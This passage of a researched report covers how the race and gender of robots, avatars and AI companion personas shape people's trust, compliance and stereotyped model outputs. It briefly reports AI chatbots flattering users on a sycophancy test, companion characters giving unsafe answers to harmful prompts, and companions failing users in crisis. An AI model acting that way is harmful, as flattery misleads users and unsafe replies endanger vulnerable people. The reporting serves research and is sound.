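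The choice of video can make a large difference to the women's figures. Knowles had the lowest share of dehumanising comments of all six, probably because many people who watch her interviews are fans. Strait and colleagues take the androids' higher figures as a sign that people feel freer to abuse something that is not human. A fairer comparison would use unknown women, or give one android several faces.

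Avatars would make that comparison easy, since a designer can change an avatar's skin and features and keep everything else the same. In 2009, health researchers Bickmore and colleagues designed two virtual nurses, one White and one African American, to match the patients who would use them. Strait and colleagues also cite virtual reality experiments in which racial aversion affected how close people came to an avatar and whether they did what it asked.

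The earlier experiments with Liao's therapy chatbots and Cheney's animated tutors gave conflicting results on whether matching the user's race helps. Neither shows that users in general would rate a virtual doctor of one race above an otherwise identical doctor of another.

### Evidence that race matters little

Banks and Koban (2022), in *A Kind Apart*, tested whether people apply human stereotypes about race and sex to a humanoid robot. They gave it dark or light skin and stereotypically male or female traits. Scientific American reports that they described these features as having "scant influence". People mainly applied stereotypes about robots instead.

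This fits the Pepper experiment, in which the strongest stereotype also seemed to be about robots. If people already have a stereotype of robots, skin tone may add little to it, though it could still have some effect. People could also describe dark and light robots in the same terms and still react a few milliseconds more slowly to one of them, so this result does not contradict the shooting experiments.

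Lionel Obadia, the anthropologist who found no significant role for race in his fieldwork, told Scientific American that racism is "much more a human problem rather than a robotic one". He thinks the whole debate takes American ideas about race for granted.

His observations are valuable because he watched people deal with actual machines in ordinary settings. But he could compare how people treat dark and light robots only if they met both, which seldom happens. Sparrow (2019), in *Do robots have race?*, examined the 125 most humanlike robots in the ABOT database and found only three with mainly black or brown surfaces. An observer who watches people greet white robots can learn whether anyone mentions race, but not whether they would treat a dark robot differently. An observer in a hotel lobby also could not see a delay of 8 milliseconds.

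Obadia is right that most of the evidence comes from Americans. Some comes from elsewhere, but it concerns different groups. *The Role of Name, Origin, and Voice Accent* cites a study by Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt in which German participants preferred a robot described as coming from Germany to one described as coming from Turkey. The cue was a stated origin, so a provider could provoke the same reaction with a name or a line of backstory, whatever the robot's colour.

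### What could reconcile the results?

Differences between the tasks explain some of the conflict between the findings. The shooting task gives people under a second to judge a threat and draws on a stereotype that links Black men with danger. Reading a small robot's gestures or asking a receptionist for a room key is unlikely to bring that stereotype to mind. A bias in one setting therefore doesn't imply lower trust in another.

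It may also matter whether people see several colours together. In the shooting experiments, each participant saw dark and light robots in quick succession, so colour was one of the few things that changed. Ogunyale's participants each saw only one robot, and their responses didn't differ by colour. A buyer choosing from a menu of skin tones sees several colours, as in the shooting experiments, while a hotel guest who meets one robot is more like Ogunyale's participants. The android comments are an exception, since people reacted to one video at a time, but those androids' faces left little doubt about race.

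Attempts to test whether lifelike skin matters more than coloured plastic have not shown that it does, though the evidence above makes it a reasonable guess. Addison and colleagues chose Nao, InMoov and Robosapien to cover a range from machine-like to humanlike, but participants rated them about equally humanlike. In the first experiment by He and colleagues, human-likeness did vary but had no clear effect on the sorting by colour. Neither team used a robot with a realistic face, so their results provide little evidence about a product like UBTECH's U1.

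The questions may also have produced some of the effects. When Addison and colleagues offered a list of races, 86% of people in the first experiment and 75% in the second assigned one to the robots. People who had to choose may have picked the race that best matched a robot's colour without thinking of the robot as having a race. Sparrow suggests asking people to describe robots in their own words, to see whether they mention race unprompted, and then repeating the experiments with real robots in the places where companies plan to use them.

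### Is a white robot neutral?

Sparrow, a philosopher and one of Bartneck's co-authors in 2018, argues that if people do read race into a robot's colour, a white robot may not be a neutral choice. He starts from the view, common in the social sciences, that race lies in how people classify and treat one another rather than in the body. On this view, a robot can have a race even though it has no ancestry, provided that most people assign it one, largely agree on which, and respond to it accordingly.

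Sparrow then points out that 90 of the 125 robots he counted (72%) were entirely or mostly white. Of these, 61 were all white apart from grey or black joints, 21 were white with a splash of another colour, and eight were mostly white. Another 16 robots were silver, 14 were brightly coloured and two were grey. Companies told Ackerman that they make home robots white because white goes with people's furniture. Sparrow suspects that engineers are copying the gleaming white future of classic science fiction, in which nearly everyone was White.

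Even a silver robot may be seen as having a race. In Europe and North America, he argues, people notice the colour of those who are not White and treat being White as normal. A robot with no obvious race would then count as White by default, as a cartoon figure with no racial markers might. If so, choosing silver, a popular option in He's experiments, did not avoid the question of race, although He told Scientific American that people seemed to be using the neutral colours for that purpose.

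Sparrow's strongest historical example is Rastus, a robot that the American company Westinghouse took on tour in the 1930s. It had black rubber skin and wore cotton overalls, and in its act someone shot an apple off its head. A newspaper caption called it a "Realistic Mechanical Negro". Sparrow reasons that if a black surface could make a robot Black, a white one might make it White, though he grants that this is not proof. Audiences could also have identified Rastus as Black from its caricatured facial features and sharecropper's clothes.

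The experiments support the argument only indirectly. In Addison's first experiment, 65% of participants called the light Nao White, but the team had recoloured it to match a White woman's skin. Bartneck's team had done the same, and he told Ackerman that they had deliberately not used Nao's ordinary white plastic. These results do not show that people see the factory version as White, though they might well do so. Ogunyale's robots did have ordinary black and white shells, but nobody asked participants what race the robots were.

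But Sparrow also suggests that people might associate a robot servant with Black or Brown workers even when its surface is white. The word "robot" comes from a 1920 Czech play about artificial workers, and American stories about robot uprisings drew on fears of slave revolt. Making robot servants darker could strengthen that association. Sparrow leaves it to experiments to show which of these opposing influences is stronger.

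### The argument over Tesla's Optimus

Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, is mostly white with a black head and black panels, and commentators have interpreted it in incompatible ways. When Tesla presented the concept in 2021, the digital ethics expert Davi Ottenheimer argued that it evoked both blackface (White performers' caricatures of Black people) and the fantasy of a Black servant who can be controlled. Edward Jones-Imhotep, a historian of science and technology, also saw a link to blackface. Joury (2021) thought the robot looked a little like a light-skinned woman in a black headdress and wondered, in *Do Robots Have a Race?*, whether it was a statement against religious bias.

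Sparrow told Scientific American that he sees Optimus as white. He suspects Tesla avoided coloring the robot white all over so that the company could defend the design. Obadia thinks the argument is an example of how a preoccupation with race can distort what people see.

By Sparrow's test, a robot has a race only if most people assign it one and largely agree on which. These commentators disagree, which is some reason to doubt that Optimus has an obvious race, but they are experts on technology or ethics, not a sample of the people who will work beside it. Tesla would learn more from asking a few hundred of those people to describe the robot in their own words than from further commentary.

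Bartneck, whose experiment began much of this research, warned Scientific American against sensationalism. Reviewers had accused his 2018 paper of sensationalism. He told Ackerman that nine reviewers wrote about 6,000 words on the 5,000-word paper, mostly about terms such as "Caucasian" and "color", and that the conference refused to hold a panel discussion on it. In *Robots And Racism* (2019), an episode of the Human-Robot Interaction podcast, he called the study trivial compared with the damage that racism does to people.

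He still argues for more varied robots. The Daily Signal quotes him asking readers to picture white robots in positions of authority across Africa or India. That worry depends on how many robots are white and what jobs they do, so it would remain even if there turned out to be no difference in reaction times.

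## Do people comply more with some appearances than others?

In the summer of 2008, a humanoid robot at the Museum of Science in Boston asked visitors for donations in a male or female voice. Siegel, Breazeal and Norton (2009) found in *Persuasive Robotics* that men were more likely to donate when the robot had the female voice, while women showed little preference.

### The museum experiment

Siegel's (2009) thesis, also titled *Persuasive Robotics*, describes the experiment. Each visitor received five one-dollar bills for taking part and stepped behind a curtain to meet the robot, which was about 1.2 metres tall and could move its face and arms. The robot explained its hardware, argued that donations would help spread technology more evenly around the world, and asked for money for research at the MIT Media Lab. Visitors could put any of their dollars into a box and keep the rest. Only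 the robot's voice varied, so the experiment did not test the effect of its appearance.

In the main comparison, 87 visitors gave these average amounts:

| Visitors | Female voice | Male voice |
|---|---|---|
| Men | $2.78 | $1.96 |
| Women | $2.47 | $2.61 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But most people gave either all five dollars or nothing, so Siegel also counted how many gave anything. People were significantly more likely to give something when the voice was female, and men accounted for most of the difference.

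The pattern changed when visitors were with other people. Women alone with the robot gave more often to the male voice, but women who came in with others gave more often to the female one. Men preferred the female voice when alone and showed almost no preference when with others. Dividing 87 people by gender, voice and whether they were alone leaves about 11 in each group, so a handful of visitors could have produced this result.

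Siegel also pooled these visitors with others from earlier in the summer. Among people who were not offered a handshake, 83.1% (69 of 83) donated when the robot had a female voice and 56.0% (28 of 50) when it had a male one. The gap is 27 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 11 to 43. Perugia and Lisy report that the published paper had 134 participants, who seem to be largely the same group.

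Even 11 points would matter to a charity, but the voice may not explain the whole gap. In the first part of the summer, the robot always had the female voice and recited its script without responding to visitors. This seemed to frustrate people, so the team made it ask simple questions, such as the visitor's name. The team introduced the male voice only after that change. About 46 of the 83 people who heard the female voice seem to have met the earlier version, and across the whole study visitors gave less often to the version that asked questions. Siegel found no significant effect of the questions in the pooled group, but the effects of the voice and the script change are still hard to separate.

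The team also used each voice for long stretches, often days apart, so that visitors waiting outside would not overhear the other one. If visitors on one day happened to be more generous, that could look like an effect of the voice. There was only one recording of each voice, and Siegel acknowledges that the woman's may simply have been more persuasive.

### Later attempts

Makenova and colleagues (2018) and You and Lin (2019) repeated the donation request with smaller robots and fewer people (36 and 64 participants, respectively). Perugia and Lisy report that people gave more to the female robot in Makenova's experiment, but list no overall difference in donations in You and Lin's.

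Based on research on persuasion between people, Siegel had expected the opposite result, that visitors would respond better to a robot of their own gender. Guadagno and colleagues had found this pattern in a virtual reality experiment where virtual men and women argued for a change in university policy. Men were much more easily persuaded by a virtual man, while women showed only a slight preference for their own gender. Siegel suggests that privacy explains the difference, because the people in virtual reality gave their opinions on a questionnaire, whereas museum visitors had to donate or refuse in front of the robot.

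If that is right, a robot's gender could have opposite effects at a hotel's front desk and on a feedback form that the guest fills in later. Siegel's data do not fit the explanation well, though, because visitors tended to rate the robot of the other gender as more credible even though they also filled in their questionnaires out of the robot's sight.

### Imaginary hotels and restaurants

Research on service robots has mostly relied on imagined encounters. In Washington State University's *People prefer interacting with female robots in hotels* (2022), Soobin Seo describes a survey in which about 170 people considered hypothetical encounters with hotel robots. They felt more comfortable with female robots than with male ones, especially when the robots had more human features. Because the encounters were hypothetical, the survey did not test whether people would do what a robot asked.

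A Pennsylvania State University team came closer to measuring compliance. In their first study, described in WIA Report's *Penn State Study Investigates How a Robot's "Gender" Can Influence Consumer Decisions* (2025), 239 people rated their own sense of power from 1 to 7, then imagined a robot recommending a dish in a restaurant they had never visited. The robot was grey to suggest a man or pink to suggest a woman. Its gender mainly affected people who felt they had little power, and the male version influenced them more, according to Hospitality Net's *Gender Characteristics of Service Robots Can Influence Customer Decisions*. For a second study, the researchers recruited 156 students, reasoning that students have little power because they depend on their teachers. This time, a face on an iPad showed the robot's gender.

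The two results are compatible because guests may feel more at ease with one robot but still take the other's advice. A restaurant could cheaply test whether the second effect is real by changing its robot's face each week and counting how many diners order the recommended dish.

Other service studies also did not measure behaviour. Perugia and Lisy describe a 2022 study in which people were more inclined to use a cooperative female robot than a competitive male one. The robots differed in both personality and gender, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. In another study, customers felt more comfortable and more in control when the robot's gender matched their own, but they did not think better of the company.

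### Haggling with a Black, Asian or white bot

In *I'm Only Human?* (Davis, Olsen and colleagues, 2023), participants pretended to book a three-night trip to New York, with no real hotel bill to pay, and tried to negotiate the best price for a hotel with a chatbot, according to George Washington University's *New Study*. The three chatbots were identical except for their cartoon avatars, one of which was Black, one Asian and one white.

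Participants rated the Black bot as the most competent and the most human, and those who dealt with it were the most satisfied with their negotiation. GW Today's *In Interactions with AI, Does Race Matter?* reports that the researchers had predicted the opposite, based on how people judge other people. The result for participants' behavior is weaker. The abstract of *I'm Only Human?* describes only "some evidence of more favorable negotiation behaviors".

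A hotel would need to know what its guests paid. Their satisfaction is a poor guide to this, because a guest may be very satisfied after negotiating a third off the price.

*We're Only Human*, a conference poster by four of the same researchers (Olsen, Perry and colleagues, 2020), describes a similar negotiation in which 441 online workers bargained live over a holiday rental. The researchers recorded each person's opening offer and how long the bargaining took, measures a hotel could also use. The poster may describe the same experiment as the 2023 paper or an earlier version of it.

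Davis explains the ratings by expectation violation, the idea that people react more strongly when something turns out better than they expected. Davis told the University of Georgia's *Racial stereotypes vary in digital interactions* that some participants said Black people were less competent but also said the Black bot was more competent. If this explanation is right, the bot benefits from low expectations, so its advantage should shrink as Black avatars become common. The advantage could also reverse when the bot performs badly, because that would confirm what people expected.

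Simpler explanations are possible. The study used only one cartoon for each race, so participants may have liked that particular drawing. They may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, since the researchers asked them about racial groups as well as about the bot. Further studies could start by using several drawings of each race and offering a real discount.

### Cooperating with a bot labelled "female"

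The second-largest difference in behaviour, after the museum's, comes from an experiment that used no face or voice. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma online. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both do well if both cooperate and badly if both defect, but a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

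Before each choice, participants saw an icon and a line of text identifying their partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. They then chose whether to cooperate or defect, and predicted what their partner would do. The predictions help show why someone defected. A participant who expected the partner to cooperate was exploiting them, while one who expected the partner to defect may only have been protecting themselves.

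Participants cooperated with female-labelled partners 58.6% of the time and with male-labelled ones 39.7% of the time. The table combines these rates with the published breakdown of motives to show what happened per 100 decisions, pooling human and AI partners.

| What participants did | Partner labelled female | Partner labelled male |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 59 | 40 |
| Defected, expecting the partner to cooperate | 20 | 11 |
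| Defected, expecting the partner to defect | 21 | 49 |

People cooperated more with partners labelled female, but also exploited them nearly twice as much. They mostly expected a "female" partner to cooperate, and a fair number defected to take advantage of that. When people defected against a "male" partner, it was mainly because they did not trust him.

The pattern was similar for humans and bots. The only significant difference in cooperation was that people cooperated less with a female-labelled bot than with a female-labelled human. The researchers state in their summary that people distrusted male-labelled bots more than male-labelled humans, but they report in their results that distrust was most frequent toward male humans. This contradiction does not affect the comparison between female and male labels.

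A company cannot assume that a feminine face or voice would have the same effect as a gender label. In the text experiment by Han and colleagues, calling an AI manager "she" or "he" made no difference to how people rated it. Their result may differ from that of Bazazi and colleagues because each of Han's participants read about one manager, whereas Bazazi's published margins of error imply that each person made about eight decisions, one for each combination of labels. Someone who sees the gender change from round to round, and little else, has more reason to react to it than a hotel guest, who usually deals with one receptionist.

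The exploitation result is still a warning for businesses that choose a female character because customers cooperate with it. If the label has the same effect outside the game, more guests might also invent complaints to get refunds from that character.

### Do matched avatars help patients and pupils?

The longer abstract of *I'm Only Human?* refers to evidence that customers are more satisfied and human sales agents perform better when the two are demographically similar. If the same were true of avatars, hospitals and schools would benefit most, because a patient who hides a symptom or skips a medicine can come to serious harm.

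DeCamp, a researcher interviewed for CU Anschutz's *Do chatbot avatars prompt bias in health care*, suggested that patients may share more with a chatbot they perceive as being of their own race. This is a hypothesis, and Medical Xpress (2023) notes that there is little evidence on it. Liao's experiment with therapy chatbots, described earlier, comes closest to testing this, but it measured how comfortable people felt about confiding, not what they confided. Bickmore's team acted on the idea by matching virtual nurses to patients. To show that matching helps, the team would have had to give some patients an unmatched nurse and compare, for example, how many in each group took their medicine.

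DeCamp also asked whether designers should use such an effect if it exists. An avatar that leads patients to mention a symptom they would have hidden may help them, but the same avatar could pressure them into a treatment they do not want. DeCamp is more comfortable letting patients choose the avatar, which may show respect for groups that health services have treated badly.

Some robot experiments have measured how much people talk, which is a precondition for disclosure. In a 2005 study by Powers and colleagues, 33 young adults discussed first dates with a robot. Perugia and Lisy report that men and women both said more words to the robot of the other gender, so matching the robot's gender to the user's would have made these conversations shorter. Word counts don't show whether anyone revealed anything private, and a robot's gender may matter most when the topic is first dates.

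Girls benefit from learning to program in pairs with other girls, so Pfeifer and Lugrin (2018) tested whether a female robot would help women in the same way. They had 45 women learn to build a web page with a robot called either Lena or Leon, and found no support for the female robot as a role model. Moreno and Flowerday's experiment with animated tutors, described earlier, also didn't support matching tutors to students by ethnicity.

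Matching has clearer effects on young children's behaviour. In experiments by Sandygulova and colleagues, children played more with a robot of their own gender, stood closer to it and smiled at it more. In one experiment, though, the younger children looked happier with a robot of the other gender. A school might use matching to get a shy six-year-old to approach a robot, but these measures do not show whether the child then learns more.

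A tutor can also look like a stereotypical expert on its subject without resembling the pupil. McDonnell and Mutlu cite a 2010 study in which students' learning depended partly on whether an animated tutor fit that stereotype. That would give a school a reason to choose stereotypical tutors even if it would rather not.

### How much else matters?

Siegel also varied things other than the voice in the museum experiment, which allows a rough comparison. Near the end of some sessions, the robot offered the visitor a handshake before it asked for money.

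| Comparison | Share who donated | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Female or male voice, no handshake | 83.1% or 56.0% | 27 points |
| Female or male voice, handshake | 72.0% or 66.7% | 5 points |
| With company or alone, no handshake | about 73% in both cases | almost none |
| With company or alone, handshake | 97.0% or 41.4% | 56 points |

Among visitors who were offered a handshake, 32 of the 33 who were with other people donated, compared with 12 of the 29 who were alone. This difference was twice the largest difference that the robot's voice made. MIT Media Lab's *Persuasive Robotics* interprets it as an effect of other people seeing the handshake. The low donation rate among visitors who were alone suggests that some found it awkward to shake hands with a robot in a curtained room.

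Only 12 people met the robot that had a male voice and offered its hand, so it is unclear whether a handshake makes the voice matter less. Visitors gave about the same amount on average at 2.5 feet from the robot as at 5 feet. They gave somewhat more when they could see the human operator and knew that the operator controlled the robot, but the difference just missed statistical significance. They may have given more because they felt that refusing the robot meant refusing a person.

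Competence also influences whose advice people follow. McDonnell and Mutlu report that in the experiment comparing an avatar, a robot and a person as advisers, people reliably recognised the expert when it was the robot or the person. A character's realism can also matter. Torre and colleagues asked people to imagine a crash landing and choose items they would need to survive. Participants accepted more suggestions from a cartoon-like character than from a photorealistic one, although they had also found the photorealistic one unattractive.

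The most relevant evidence on real purchases is a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues, summarised in uxpsychology's *Do users prefer chatbots over humans*. Chatbots closed sales as well as human staff did when customers did not know they were chatbots, but sales fell when the company told them. Telling customers that they are dealing with a machine may affect sales more than the bot's skin tone or hairstyle does.

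None of these experiments compared the effect of appearance with the effect of the argument's quality. A museum could test this by having its robot give visitors either a good or a poor reason to donate, in each of several male and female voices. The Pepper and AI manager experiments described earlier suggest that task and outcome would matter more than gender, but they measured ratings rather than compliance.

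### Small samples and missing results

The museum study also shows how easily chance can produce a finding. Siegel measured seven outcomes. A full analysis of the robot's voice, the visitor's gender and whether the visitor was alone tests seven effects on each outcome (each factor alone, each pair, and all three together). That makes 49 tests, of which two or three would be significant at the usual 5% threshold even if none of the factors had any effect.

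The thesis includes the nonsignificant results, such as the average donations. In the abstract of the published paper, Siegel and colleagues report that men were more likely to donate to the female robot but leave out the amounts. This is normal practice, but someone who reads only abstracts will get a stronger impression than the data support. Experiments that show no effect are also less likely to be published, so published effects are probably larger than the true ones on average.

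The direction of the effect also varies. The female voice did better in the museum, but the male robot had more influence in the imaginary restaurant. Men responded more to the opposite gender in the museum and to their own in virtual reality. Differences between settings may explain some of this variation, but a provider could still find a published experiment to support almost any choice.

### A company tests two avatars

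A company with thousands of users can detect effects that a museum study would miss, and it need not publish them. Suppose an online shop shows one sales avatar, a young woman, to 5,000 users and another, an older man, to 5,000 others. (The figures are invented.) The first makes 600 sales (12%) and the second 500 (10%). To see whether chance could explain the gap, the company divides it by its standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

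average sales rate = 1,100 / 10,000 = 0.11

standard error = √(0.11 × 0.89 × (1/5,000 + 1/5,000)) ≈ 0.0063

z = (0.12 − 0.10) / 0.0063 ≈ 3.2

If the two avatars really sold equally well, a gap this large would appear in only about 14 of every 10,000 tests like this one. The true gap is probably between 0.8 and 3.2 percentage points.

This effect is tiny by the standards of psychology, since only two more users in every 100 bought something, but it means 20% more sales for the shop. A researcher would need about 3,800 people for each avatar to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is nearly as many as took part in all 35 papers in Perugia and Lisy's review.

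The test shows that one picture sold more than the other. It does not show why, because the two avatars differ in age as well as gender, and perhaps also in their smiles or clothes. The software that runs the shop does not need a reason. Suppose that it divides each week's users between the avatars in proportion to the previous week's sales. In the second week the young woman gets 600 / 1,100, or 54.5%, of the users. As long as the sales rates stay at 12% and 10%, the ratio of users grows by a factor of 1.2 every week:

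| Week | Users who see the young woman |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 54.5% |
| 6 | 71% |
| 11 | 86% |
| 21 | 97% |

Nearly all users now see a young woman's face because of a preference that changed the decisions of two users in 100. No manager asked for this, and the program contains no rule about gender or age.

Results can look balanced overall and still follow a stereotype. Suppose the shop sells power tools and skin cream to equal numbers of users, and the software adjusts which avatar it shows in each department separately. The male avatar sells to 12% of tool customers and the female avatar to 10%, and the figures are reversed for skin cream. Each avatar starts with an overall sales rate of 11%, so a manager who looked only at the totals would see no difference. By week 21, 97% of tool customers would see the male avatar and 97% of skin cream customers would see the female one, but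 the shop as a whole would still show each avatar to exactly half its users.

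## What does a language model do with the identity a user selects?

The online shop in the last example only swapped one picture for another. In many companion apps, the user's choice can also change what the character says, because the app passes that choice to a language model as text. Two users who ask the same question may get different answers because one picked a 22-year-old woman and the other a 60-year-old man.

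### From the menu to the reply

Suppose a user creates a companion called Rosa and picks "woman", "Hispanic" and "65" from menus. The app inserts these choices into a persona prompt, the hidden text that describes the character the model should play. The prompt might begin "You are Rosa, a 65-year-old Hispanic woman." Whenever the user sends a message, the app gives the model this prompt, the recent conversation and the new message, and the model generates a reply that fits all three.

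The prompt leaves out how Rosa talks, what she eats and whether she loses her temper. The model fills these gaps from patterns in its training text. If the user asks about her weekend, the model may reply that she cooked for her grandchildren, although neither the user nor the company mentioned any.

An assigned identity can affect the substance of a language model's answers. *AI Will Always Love You* (Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT answered that physically disabled people are as good at mathematics as anyone else. But when told to play a physically disabled person, it replied that its disability prevented it from doing calculations.

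Companies rarely publish their persona prompts, but the website of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, exposed several, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. One was for Ani, an anime-style romantic companion. A copy posted by Baoyu, in *xAI Ani System Prompt*, describes her as 22 and "girly, cute", with a small-town childhood, a taste for indie music and a dislike of people who judge her by her looks. xAI wrote much of Ani's personality, which left less for the model to invent.

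Other companies describe the process in their guides and advertising. Inworld, which provides software for building AI characters, offers a drop-down menu for a character's stage of life and tells developers that the choice affects language, mannerisms and maturity. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, Nomi users choose a gender, a relationship type and traits such as shy or flirty, and can add a backstory. Nomi and its competitor Kindroid advertise that the backstory shapes the character.

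A backstory can affect the replies only if it reaches the model, but an app can show users a picture without passing it to the model. Convai, another maker of character software, has developers write a character's description in one section and design its avatar in another. Storychat, an app for publishing characters, tells creators that some of the introductions on a profile are only for people to read and do not affect the AI. So giving a companion darker skin may or may not change its replies, depending on how the app works.

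Many characters have no stated race. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that in a sample of popular characters on Character.AI, 23% of the descriptions gave an age and only 16% gave an ethnicity. A character's name or well-known fictional source may still suggest a race to the model.

### Three hundred personas, two questionnaires

Wang and colleagues, who also interviewed companion users, tested prompts that do state a race. They combined five races, two genders, three income levels and ten age bands into 300 personas. Each prompt gave the model one persona, such as a lower-income Black woman of around 40, and asked it to rate how well a list of statements described it.

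The statements came from two questionnaires designed for people. The aggression questionnaire has 29 statements, such as "I have trouble controlling my temper", and the submissiveness questionnaire has 16, such as "I continue to apologize for minor mistakes." Each is rated from 1 to 5, so aggression scores can range from 29 to 145 and submissiveness scores from 16 to 80. The researchers chose these two traits because Americans have long stereotyped some groups, including Black and Indigenous people, as aggressive and others, including Asian people, as submissive.

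The researchers gave each persona both questionnaires three times on three small models: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and two that anyone can download, Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B. The table shows the average aggression score for each race, adjusted for gender, income and age.

| Stated race | GPT-5-nano | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 96.9 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Asian | 89.1 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
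| Black | 100.5 | 97.1 | 103.2 |
| Hispanic | 99.4 | 97.2 | 103.3 |
| Indigenous | 103.3 | 108.2 | 106.9 |

The racial gaps were largest in Ministral, mainly because its White personas scored so low. The three models' scores were within about five points of each other for Indigenous personas but differed by more than 20 for White ones. Asian personas scored as less aggressive than White ones in GPT-5-nano but more aggressive in Ministral. Someone who recreated a companion in an app with a different model could therefore get a noticeably different character.

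All three models scored Asian personas as more submissive than White ones. The gap among men was 5.9 points in GPT-5-nano, 11.8 in Ministral and 5.0 in Qwen. The published coefficients imply gaps of 3.8, 10.2 and 4.9 among women. A five-point gap is about a third of a point per statement. Wang and colleagues infer that the association is strong enough in the models' training text to persist after each company's later adjustments, though they did not examine that text.

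They also report that GPT-5-nano showed almost no racial difference in aggression, apart from the low Asian score. But the coefficients they cite compare only male personas across races. Among female personas, the same regression puts aggression scores about 6 points higher for Black personas than for White ones, 5 points higher for Hispanic personas and 10 points higher for Indigenous personas. It also puts Black women about 4 points below White women in submissiveness, which fits the stereotype of Black women as hostile. The evidence that the pattern differs among women is weak, because the regression terms for that difference were not significant when tested together. Still, it would be premature to conclude that OpenAI had removed racial stereotypes about aggression from this model.

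Gender and age had more consistent effects. In every model, and for every race, female personas scored as less aggressive and more submissive than male ones. Personas aged 65 or over scored as less aggressive than those in their early twenties, by 20 points in GPT-5-nano, 12.5 in Ministral and 5 in Qwen. In GPT-5-nano, that difference is bigger than any between races, so a user's choice of age could change how aggressive a character seems more than their choice of race does.

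Lower-income personas scored as both more aggressive and more submissive than middle-income ones in all three models. Wang and colleagues interpret this combination as a general stereotype of people with low status. A user could trigger this stereotype by writing a backstory about growing up poor, even if the product has no menu for choosing an income.

### Do the answers predict the conversation?

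A model that describes its character as hot-tempered may still write mild replies. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), researchers told models to be agreeable. The models then described themselves as more agreeable, but their behaviour on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) mostly did not change. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that 25 models' responses to statements about themselves poorly predicted their choices in scenarios based on those statements.

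*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on four tasks and found that their answers to broad personality questions barely predicted their behaviour. Answers about what the model intended to do in a specific task predicted behaviour about as well as they do for people (an average r of 0.40 on three of the tasks), provided that the task followed in the same conversation. On the fourth task, which measured implicit bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to be unbiased gave more stereotyped answers. Persona prompts made models' answers about themselves more consistent between conversations, but did not make their behaviour match those answers.

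The audit's statements are mostly broad, and a user would chat with a companion in a separate conversation. The scores are therefore good evidence that these models associate a stated race with a temperament, but weak evidence of how a companion would behave. Even a model that gave Black and White personas identical ratings could still write stereotyped dialogue.

When Wang and colleagues were preparing their interviews, they first had people role-play ordinary scenes with a companion, such as meeting at a party. Race made so little difference in these trials that the researchers learned almost nothing about its effect. They switched to questions adapted from the questionnaires, such as whether the companion would use violence to protect its rights. Race may matter much less in everyday chat than when someone asks about violence.

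The audit's prompts also contained much less detail than a real app's. If a Nomi user picks "confident" as a trait, that word may outweigh anything the model associates with the character's race. And because the prompts stated race in words, the audit does not show what happens when a user only picks a face.

Grogan and colleagues tested something closer to companion apps by telling models to be the user's girlfriend, wife, boyfriend, husband or partner. In one test, the models paired words such as "powerful" and "timid" with names such as Eric and Dianne. The bias score was 0 if a model treated men and women alike and 1 if it gave every negative word to the women and every positive word to the men. In the largest Llama 3 model, female personas increased bias in pairings about abuse. In pairings about submissiveness, the same model was most biased with no persona and least biased with a female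 one. Those Llama models are now old, but the mixed result is a reason to test each kind of stereotype separately.

A more direct test would be to send the same several hundred ordinary messages to versions of a companion that differ only in stated race, and count how often each version apologises, disagrees or swears. Repeating the test with versions that differ only in their picture would show whether the user's choice of face affects the model's replies.

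### Are some characters less safe?

The largest study of characters' replies, *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025), tested safety on 16 platforms. On each platform, the researchers divided 5,000 questions designed to provoke harmful answers among 100 popular characters, then divided the same questions among 100 randomly chosen ones. Software judged 65.1% of the characters' answers unsafe, compared with 17.7% of those from a set of general-purpose models.

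The researchers then compared each character's rate of unsafe answers with the average for its platform. Race made a negligible difference, and male, female and non-binary characters had similar rates. Child characters gave unsafe answers about 10 percentage points less often than average, but platforms do not let them produce adult content, and characters with that restriction were generally safer.

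A character's occupation and personality were much more strongly linked to unsafe answers than its race or gender. Villains, criminals and sex workers gave unsafe answers at least 15 points more often than average, and cruel characters about 13 points more often. Humble characters gave them about 10 points less often than average. Body type was somewhat linked to unsafe answers, with characters described as weak 8 points below average and overweight ones 5 points above. But users wrote these characters, and someone who made a character physically strong may also have made it violent, so body type itself may not have changed the answers.

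These results are compatible with the audit, because an Asian character who apologises constantly and never disagrees would fit a stereotype without giving an unsafe answer. Wei and colleagues also asked each question in a new chat, so they could not observe how a character behaves over weeks.

Changing a character's role may not help much in a crisis. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested how three Character.AI characters (a bully, a friend and a therapist) and a Replika companion responded to simulated users in crisis. Once the users reached the planning stage, 70% to 100% of conversations contained at least five warning signs of harm, depending on the user and the character. The test did not vary the characters' race or gender.

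### What users wanted from a companion's race

Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 users of AI companions, who disagreed about how much a companion's stated race should show. Five were Asian, five were Black or partly Black, one was White and one was Hispanic. One Asian participant wanted familiarity and said they would rather have an Asian father character comfort them after an upsetting day.

The version that brought up its race, which most participants liked less, produced lines such as "Growing up as an Asian woman, I've learned to balance gratitude with boundaries." One participant called this "forced", but complained that the other version made no attempt to fit the culture. She wanted something subtler and suggested that the app ask users about their preferences. Another expected no major differences between races, except perhaps in certain foods or sports.

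Some participants were disappointed when a stereotype was missing. One Black participant said that Black people always want to defend themselves, and felt that the companion's milder answers undermined this. Another participant, who thought of Black men as tougher, liked that the companion did not fit that image.

Other participants wanted a companion of a different race to get an outside point of view. This worries Wang and colleagues, because a user may mistake the model's output for the views of a real community. One participant also saw a risk that a company could choose a character's race to win the user's trust.

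### Liv, Meta's "proud Black queer momma"

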